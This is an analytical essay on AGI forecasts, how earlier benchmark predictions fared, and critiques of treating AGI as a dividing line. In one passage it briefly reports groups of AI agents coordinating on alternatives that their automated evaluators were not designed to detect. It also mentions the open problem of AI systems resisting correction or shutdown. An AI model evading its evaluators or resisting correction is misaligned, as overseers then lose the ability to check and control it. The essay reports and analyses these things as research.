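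This is a sensible way to update a model, but it relies on runs that were unlikely under that model. If the model's structure caused the error, selecting different inputs won't correct it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes.

The close agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on measurements from a single company, including staff reports and benchmark scores that may share the same biases. Several extend a recent trend without modelling the feedback loop, so they could predict progress that is too slow if automation speeds up further, or too fast if Anthropic has already automated the easiest parts of research.

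*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against the compute objection, since METR saw much more of Anthropic's data than outsiders can. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, and a bottleneck may not be obvious until it slows the faster parts of the work.

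### Erdil's longer forecast

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. That is much later than the AI Futures Project's dates, but earlier than the multi-decade forecasts he used to make. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

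In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil based his longer forecast mainly on the compute objection. He argued that software progress depends on compute and data as well as research effort, so automating the researchers would soon leave compute and data in short supply. He also thought that AI still lacked several abilities needed to automate remote work, and that developers might need large increases in compute to obtain them. Even if AI sped up coding, those increases would take time because chips, power stations and data centres have to be built.

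METR's estimate doesn't refute this argument. A company could double its rate of progress by automating programming and then stay near that rate because its experiments take as long as before. Erdil's view would look much weaker if Anthropic's progress kept accelerating through 2027 even though its compute grew no faster. It would look stronger if employees kept reporting larger gains in their own productivity while the company's models improved no faster than in late 2026.

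## How earlier forecasts fared when progress jumped

Forecasts of when AI will automate its own research range from 2027 to beyond 2040, and nobody can score them yet. But since 2021 forecasters have also made many shorter-term predictions about test scores, revenue and particular feats, and a good number of these can now be checked.

A full forecast gives a range as well as a best guess. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time and about 90% of results fall inside their 90% ranges. One result outside the range proves little, but several in a row on the same side mean the forecasters' guesses were too low or too high, or their ranges were too narrow.

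### The MATH and MMLU contests

In August 2021, the research group of Berkeley machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks for 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best AI score was then 6.9%, and MMLU, the collection of exam questions.

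For June 2022, the forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported actual scores of 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. Their forecasts were also somewhat too low on a video benchmark, but too high on a test of how accurately image classifiers label deliberately altered pictures.

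Google's Minerva model set the MATH record on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. When progress jumps, how accurate a forecast looks on a single date can depend heavily on luck.

Luck explains only part of the error. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The team gave only about a one in four chance that AI would score above 50.3%, even with four more years of progress. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Lifland, who took part, thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but very probably not the MATH one.

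A year later the MATH record was 69.6%, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared these results with forecasts made in the summer of 2022, after Minerva. Steinhardt's own forecasts held up well, with the results falling at their 41st and 66th percentiles, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but missed MMLU badly again. This second miss is harder to excuse than the first, because their median was 72.5% even though Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models' strengths would already give 74.2%. Still, two questions are too few to rank forecasters.

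A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
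| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models caused all four events in the table, so the events were closer to one large surprise than to four. Treating them as independent would overstate the surprise, because it would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'.

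Green hydrogen was more expensive, and carbon capture grew more slowly, than the forecasters expected, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across the 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The best score was 2% when Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had reached about 25%. Sarma and colleagues point out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that the contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day of the announcement. This made the jump harder to interpret, though it doesn't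 prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers.

A survey by the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 40%, and Epoch AI gives the result as 40.7%. The close match is less remarkable because some respondents answered after o3's jump. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025.

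Forecasts made eight months later, with more evidence, were less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes joining the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025 and predicting 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected slower progress. The record was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, almost reaching Todd's 2030 figure more than three years early.

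Part of the difficulty is that percentage points are a poor measure of progress on a test. The S-curve used for ECI gives a better one. The last column below converts each pair of scores into units of capability, with α set to 1.

| Period | Scores | Gain in points | Gain on the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to o3 (about a month) | 2% to 24% | 22 | 2.7 |
| o3 to the end of 2025 | 24% to 41% | 17 | 0.8 |
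| January to September 2026 | 41% to 94% | 53 | 3.1 |

A forecaster at the end of 2025 who extended the S-curve at the pace since o3 would have predicted about 55% for September 2026. Using the pace since the benchmark's release would have given about 85%, which was much closer to the actual result. In December 2025, it was defensible to treat o3 either as a one-off jump in level, as in the first forecast, or as part of the trend, as in the second.

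### Epoch AI's back-test

Forecasts that combine many benchmarks should be less exposed to surprises on any one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this by fitting a straight line to capability scores up to the start of September 2024 and extending it for a year. The line was slightly too low, and every model that set a record in that period was a reasoning model. The researchers had deliberately started the forecast just before these models appeared, a choice they call "in some sense maximally pessimistic".

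In the same data, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year on the paper's scale before progress sped up in 2024, and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. The error stayed small because even a forecaster who used only the older rate would have been 0.34 units too low after a year, which is about six months of progress at the newer rate.

Even an error of that size in forecasting the broad trend can make the forecast for a single benchmark badly wrong. If the benchmark's questions are all of similar difficulty, α is high and scores rise steeply. With α at 5, an extra 0.34 units lifts a score from 50% to 85%.

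The people who made this reconstruction already knew what had happened, so it is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than a prediction published in advance. Still, it suggests that a simple line through a broad index can stay reasonably accurate after a change of method, at least for a year.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

Todd's October 2026 review found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders predicted would happen in six months took between six and eighteen months.

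| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

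Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI helped prove one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had given such an event a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was among the few who predicted such rapid progress. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

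Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

The review covers a period in which progress sped up, so nearly anyone who extended an older trend would have underestimated it. It also relies heavily on benchmarks and mathematics, where AI improved fastest. A more varied set of predictions shows less sign of underestimation. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored ten predictions from January, five given about an 80% chance of happening within the year and five about 20%. By mid-August, AI had clearly or probably done three of the easier tasks, including getting a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably done one of the harder ones, producing mathematics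 good enough for a top journal, but was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But if Cotra's forecasts were well calibrated, there would be about four successes in the easier group and one in the harder group by the end of December. The count in August was close to that with more than four months left, so Cotra's probabilities may prove only slightly too low.

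### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems. *AI 2027* predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the actual best was 74.5%. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Some respondents had reasoned that scores rise quickly once models get past the hardest part of a benchmark, and that companies train their models specifically for SWE-bench Verified. Both arguments were sensible, and Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling.

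*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its other measures too. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company in the scenario. But OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was 0.66 times as fast as in the originally published curve, which contained an error, but 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model behind that curve.

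Some public claims failed more plainly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of its five settled predictions as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is anonymous and picks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate isn't typical of forecasters. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from an influential 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three on track, one clearly wrong (that openly available models would fade), and four still open or too early to grade.

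Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecast also reversed direction quickly. They moved their dates later during 2025, partly because they lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved the dates earlier, and in November it moved them much earlier. By then, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that had looked too fast in February.

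Good forecasts can reverse direction like this. If forecasters can tell that their next revision will bring the date forward, they should bring it forward now, so their revisions ought to go in both directions. But these dates moved by a year or more on a few months of evidence, which is a reason to treat any one of them as provisional.

### Three causes of error

The MATH forecast failed mainly because of a jump that nobody had modelled. In 2021 the best score was 6.9%, and forecasters had almost no earlier scores to extrapolate from. They could still have allowed for a jump by looking at other new benchmarks. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review noted that scores on LAMBADA, a language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Forecasters couldn't have predicted Minerva from that history, but it would have justified a much wider forecast range.

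Todd erred mostly by assuming too slow a trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. Todd also underrated small gains at low scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%.

Revenue forecasts had a similar problem. The AI Digest survey's forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Using that figure would not have closed the gap, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

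A forecast can also get a benchmark score right but mislead people about what it means, because the benchmark is easier than the skill it stands for. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research problems, where a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline. The survey forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.1, and the result was 1.13, yet AI had not automated AI research. The problems have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas real research involves huge codebases and many tasks at once. Cotra's milestones share this bias to some extent, since tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

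Allowing for such a gap can also cause errors. Todd expected new mathematics to be much harder for AI than FrontierMath's problems, which have known answers, and this was one reason for the 7% forecast. The gap turned out to be small. Forecasters therefore need evidence about each skill rather than the same discount for every benchmark.

These causes call for different corrections. A jump the forecast didn't model is a reason to widen the range, and a trend set too low is a reason to raise the expected rate of progress. If a benchmark was easier than the skill it was meant to test, even a perfect score may justify little change to an AGI forecast.

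### Few resolved questions about AGI

Nobody can check whether forecasts of AGI are well calibrated, because none of the major ones has come true or clearly failed. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are accurate on short, precise questions may still do badly on long, vague ones. The 2022 tournament offers some evidence for this. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the chance of catastrophe by 2100. Their scores therefore gave no reason to trust the worried participants more than the unworried, or the reverse. The same difficulty applies to long-range forecasts of AGI dates, although this result was about forecasts of risk.

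One of the tournament's AGI questions is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%. The superforecasters' record on benchmarks is a good reason to distrust the 1%, but using that record to produce a better estimate would require knowing how benchmark scores relate to what Bostrom would accept as AGI.

Many published track records also lack the information needed to test calibration. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It doesn't give a probability for each prediction, so readers can't tell whether 33 hits is more or fewer than its authors should have expected.

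AI systems may eventually forecast better than people. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they already match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but researchers still need to learn how far that success carries over to other kinds. Questions about AGI's arrival are an extreme case because there are no past arrivals to learn from.

Nearly all the scored forecasts also cover the same few years and the same technology. Someone who guessed high on every question about language models between 2021 and 2026 would have an excellent record, but it would give almost no evidence of whether they could recognise a slowdown.

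## The objection that AGI as a dividing line hides continuing research

An accurate forecast of AGI would be of little use if nothing in particular changed when AGI arrived. Critics have argued that no single event will mark its arrival, that aiming for it narrows research, that generality is the wrong goal, and that the term has no definite meaning without a stated range of tasks. These claims need different evidence, and someone can accept one without accepting the others.

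### No single event, and slow adoption

*AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and its effects were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI.

They divide definitions of AGI into those based on a system's effects, its internal workings and its test results. Test results are easier to observe than internal workings, but developers can train for the tests and end up with a system that isn't useful. Most people care mainly about effects, but these depend on much more than the system. For example, AI can't outperform medical researchers at running trials on patients if society doesn't let it run them. A definition based on effects could identify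 AGI only in retrospect, after AI had spread through the economy. A definition that people can check on the day a model comes out therefore reveals little about the model's effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect those effects to take decades, as they did with electricity and computing, because firms have to develop products, train staff and reorganise, and laws have to change. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the label doesn't mean they think AI will matter little. An essay they wrote with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026 calls AI transformative and expects its capabilities to keep improving quickly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take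 years. They want researchers to ask how testing could become faster, for instance by using computer simulation.

Evidence on adoption is mixed so far. Todd's review found that AI had not yet had a large effect on output or employment, but that the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown faster than superforecasters expected. The 2025 essay went too far in claiming that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, because at the time it could have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

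Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar argument to risk. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what its environment lets it do, and argue that people can limit its power at any level of capability. People can restrict a system's formal permissions in this way, but the limits don't always hold. Genewein and colleagues describe recent incidents in which groups of AI agents, after failing to reach a goal by standard methods, began to coordinate on alternatives that their automated evaluators were not designed to detect.

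### A goal that narrows research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, are concerned with what the goal does to research before anyone reaches it. They describe six problems that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People who use the same word wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that can't prove a claim wrong.
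- Researchers present political and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
- Money, fashion or luck decides which goals the field adopts.
- Developers rely on a system being "general" to put off deciding what it is for.
- Other disciplines, and the communities that AI affects, have little say.

The danger is greatest if the field puts most of its money and computing power behind one approach and that approach turns out to be wrong. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this has happened before, when researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which follow rules that people write by hand. *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, earlier made the related argument that trying to outperform people concentrates power in an engineering elite and draws effort away from AI that extends what people can do.

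Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that a wider group of people choose goals that are more specific and more varied. They concede that keeping AGI as the goal but defining it better might solve some of the problems. They reject this option partly because people usually want AGI to be a single unifying vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and it wouldn't help a funder choose between two projects that both promise benefits.

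They make a good case that these problems exist, but they don't measure how much the goal of AGI adds to them. Researchers chase benchmark records in narrow fields too. Language models may have crowded out other approaches because they worked well and sold well. And DeepMind, which was founded to build general AI, produced AlphaFold, a highly specialised system. Comparing how laboratories with and without an AGI mission divide their budgets would be more informative than any of these examples.

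### Adaptation instead of generality

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026) rejects generality as a goal. The paper, whose co-authors include neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that people are specialists who don't notice the tasks they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary chess programs beat him easily.

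Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that a human brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both sides could be right, since they disagree mainly about whether "general" refers to ideal or real conditions.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They expect many specialised systems to do better than one general system, because a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry must divide its resources between the two tasks.

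Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their argument on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other when averaged equally over every possible problem. But most of those problems have no pattern to learn, and the tasks people care about have a lot in common. A model that learns to read can use that skill in law, medicine and programming. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help, but stress that tasks can also interfere with one another. Recent results suggest that breadth is not a severe handicap. Genewein and colleagues list a candidate refutation of a major conjecture in computer science and the rewriting of a half-million-line program. Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models contributed to both.

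The term "superhuman adaptable intelligence" also has some of AGI's problems. "Any task humans can do" is broader than most definitions of AGI, since it includes physical work. Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify how fast a system must learn or what counts as useful. If people adopted the term, they could soon be arguing about whether superhuman adaptable intelligence had arrived.

Learning speed is still a promising measure. ARC-AGI-3 records something close to it, and GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline. Nobody has a comparable measure of how quickly a system learns a job. Employers would find that much more useful than a measure of how quickly it learns a small game.

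### General at what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the objection about meaning mathematically precise. A claim that a system is AGI has to specify four things:

AGI(*A* | *T*, μ, Π, *B*)

*A* is the system and *T* is the set of tasks. μ is the mix of tasks, meaning how often each one comes up. Π is the way of scoring performance, and *B* is the budget of time, computing power and other resources. Majumdar then lists nine conditions, including transfer between tasks, sensible use of tools and accurate confidence in one's own answers. The condition for breadth is:

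P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

θ is the pass mark for a task, and δ is the share of tasks that the system may fail. Suppose δ is 10%. A system that fails 2% of the tasks in an ordinary office meets the condition there. If it fails 30% of the tasks in a hospital, it doesn't meet the condition there, although it is the same system. Without a stated mix of tasks, "this system is AGI" has no definite truth value.

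Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can make a system stop being AGI, but the proof doesn't establish this. It works by replacing a share η of the mix with a task that the system fails. In the office example, the new failure rate is:

(1 − η) × 2% + η

Replacing 1% of the tasks raises the failure rate only to about 3%, and pushing it above the limit requires replacing more than 8%. A tiny change matters only if the system is already very close to the limit. The theorem assumes a change larger than δ.

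Majumdar argues that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible AI system, whether the system is AGI, and concludes that AI can't improve itself by a process that depends on certifying systems as AGI. This has little bearing on the software feedback loop, because developers only need evidence that each new model does better research than the last, which they can get by testing it on a sample of problems.

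Majumdar also calls it a "category error" to predict when AGI will arrive without specifying the mix of tasks and how to score them. This criticism fits a bare prediction of "AGI by 2030", but it applies much less to the Forecasting Research Institute's question, which specifies the occupations, the share of tasks, the human standard and the maximum cost. A more careful definition can answer this objection, but it wouldn't make firms adopt AI any faster.

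### Many small improvements or a few large ones

If progress comes steadily, through many small advances, any one of them is less likely to be a dividing line in history. Genewein and colleagues attribute the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Small improvements compound, so twenty of 10% each would make an algorithm 6.7 times as efficient.

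*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives nearly the opposite account. It attributes 88% of the reconstructed gains, at the scale of computing power used in 2023, to two changes. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Most of the other innovations the researchers tested had small effects, which together made up roughly 10% of the total.

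The 88% is a share of the *logarithm* of the gain, so the two changes outweigh everything else by even more than it suggests. If the total gain were 10,000-fold, the two changes would account for a factor of about 3,300 and everything else for a factor of 3. The estimate isn't conclusive, because it depends on extrapolation to large training runs and on which older algorithm is the starting point, but it is a good reason not to treat "many small improvements" as an established fact.

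The two large changes also became more valuable as developers used more computing power. Such ideas may have a modest effect when they are published and a huge one several years later. A smooth trend is therefore weak evidence that many small ideas produced it.

The argument about AGI depends more on when large advances happened than on how many there were. Researchers introduced both of these changes well before the claims of September 2026 and kept improving the methods afterwards. Reasoning models, which brought the clearest recent change in the pace of progress, also appeared two years before those claims. This supports the critics, because a historian who divided AI research at the first declaration of AGI would miss all three turning points.

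Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest that picturing the future as a single step change caused by AGI "could be inaccurate", and that a series of transformative changes might be more apt. They reach this view by considering that progress might keep accelerating after AGI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change over decades.

### Research that would remain after a declared AGI

The problems that would remain after AGI depend on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to store new long-term memories, so meeting their definition would take progress on that problem. The easier Metaculus question has no such requirement. Under most definitions, at least some of the following work would continue.

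Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem of learning from experience with a model that uses a software library released after its training. With enough documentation and help, the model may succeed, but the next user has to give it the same help again. Software can save notes for later, but a person who has done a job for a year has usually learned more than their notes contain.

An agent that books travel correctly 99% of the time would score very well on most benchmarks, but a company that makes 1,000 bookings a day would still have to find and deal with about ten wrong ones. Researchers would have to make the agent more reliable by reducing its errors, or teach it to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

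Once AI outperforms experts, expert answers are no longer a useful standard for evaluating it. Genewein and colleagues call for tests that work above human level, and for ways to distinguish a real leap in reasoning from a sudden rise in score caused by the test itself. Even today's agents are difficult to test on long, realistic tasks. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), almost every published evaluation of this kind lacks at least one basic safeguard, such as public logs or a record of when people stepped in to help.

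Researchers have theoretical designs for AI systems that accept correction or don't resist being switched off. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open problem to turn these designs into practical guarantees for the largest models. AGI would make this problem more urgent.

**Groups of agents.** Nobody knows how much more a group of AGI systems could do as it grows, or for which kinds of problem.

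This list is the best evidence for the simplest form of the objection, because most of these research programmes would continue after a declaration of AGI. The list doesn't show that AGI is unimportant. The first flight was a milestone even though engineers kept improving aircraft long afterwards.

### Thresholds as triggers

One reply to the critics is that governments and companies need fixed lines, even somewhat arbitrary ones. A threshold lets them decide what to do before they know whom the decision will hurt. It also stops a company from arguing, each time it builds a new model, that the rules should wait for the next one.

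This is a good defence of thresholds, but most thresholds in use measure something narrower than AGI. Genewein and colleagues cite rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute. Anthropic's early-warning threshold concerns the pace of AI research. The best-known threshold based on AGI was in a clause of the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, and the companies replaced that clause with fixed dates and a payment cap.

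Waiting for AGI could also mean acting too late. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, argued in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) that AI's abilities are very uneven. He said that some AI systems may well be dangerously capable already, so scientists should test for such abilities carefully. A system could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack and still fail a definition of AGI because it has a poor memory.

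If governments use AGI as a trigger, they need to know who controls the definition. Aguilera Briones proposes an audit of who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check the result and who may change the threshold. A government that adopted a developer's definition would give the developer some control over when its own legal duties began. When Aguilera Briones tried the audit on a strong claim that AGI had already arrived, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so others would need to repeat the exercise to show that the method gives consistent results.

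### Sudden effects and automated research

Another reply is that steady progress can have sudden consequences, as in the earlier example of an office that starts using AI once checking its drafts takes less time than writing from scratch. The argument for slow adoption is strongest for changes that require whole industries to reorganise, but some uses of AI require no reorganisation. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand security vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The system also drafted fixes, but an attacker can use a vulnerability immediately, while thousands of organisations may take months to install the fix. AI could therefore cause sudden harm in one area while productivity across the economy rises slowly. This undermines any general assurance that society will have decades to adapt. The example doesn't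 support AGI as the dividing line, however, because the system found these vulnerabilities regardless of whether people agreed it was AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that automated AI research is the most serious challenge to the view that change will be continuous. They doubt that AI can speed up research without limit, because data collection, computing power and researchers' habit of following fashionable ideas would hold it back. But they accept that they could be wrong, that the result might include "some discontinuities in impact", and that the world needs early warning. They add that AGI could arrive long before or long after such a process starts.

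In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how close agents were to doing this. They obtained the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

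The agent did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of its $3,000 budget. When automated reviewers criticised its study's design, it added caveats instead of finding a better one. The researchers repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

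The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, although bias alone is unlikely to explain scores this low. The small sample is a larger problem, because a system with a 30% chance of producing an acceptable paper would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models than the two tested.

The result is consistent with METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, because AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Human judgement could limit the acceleration if that gap persists. If new models close it, the critics' own test would show that a major obstacle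 to automated research had gone.

### Observations that would favour each side

| Question | Would support AGI as a dividing line | Would support the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Do the definitions agree? | One model meets most published definitions within a few months | Models meet them years apart and in no fixed order |
| How fast do effects follow? | Output and employment change in many industries within two years of AGI | They change over decades, one industry at a time |
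| Can AI do open-ended research? | Expert graders accept most agents' papers soon after AGI arrives, and progress keeps accelerating | Agents keep failing, or automation speeds up research well before or after AGI |
| What work remains? | Systems that meet a broad definition also learn on the job and need little checking | Each of these problems takes years of separate research |
| Does breadth reduce performance? | General systems match specialised ones that use the same computing power | Specialised systems keep winning on important tasks |
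| Does the goal narrow research? | Laboratories with an AGI mission fund as wide a range of methods as others | They drop promising methods that others then develop successfully |

Researchers could begin to answer the question in the first row now by testing each leading model against every definition that has a usable test. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more papers, which could provide evidence on open-ended research within months. Evidence about the economy will take much longer. If adoption takes decades, the first few years after AGI will look similar whether the eventual effects are enormous or modest.
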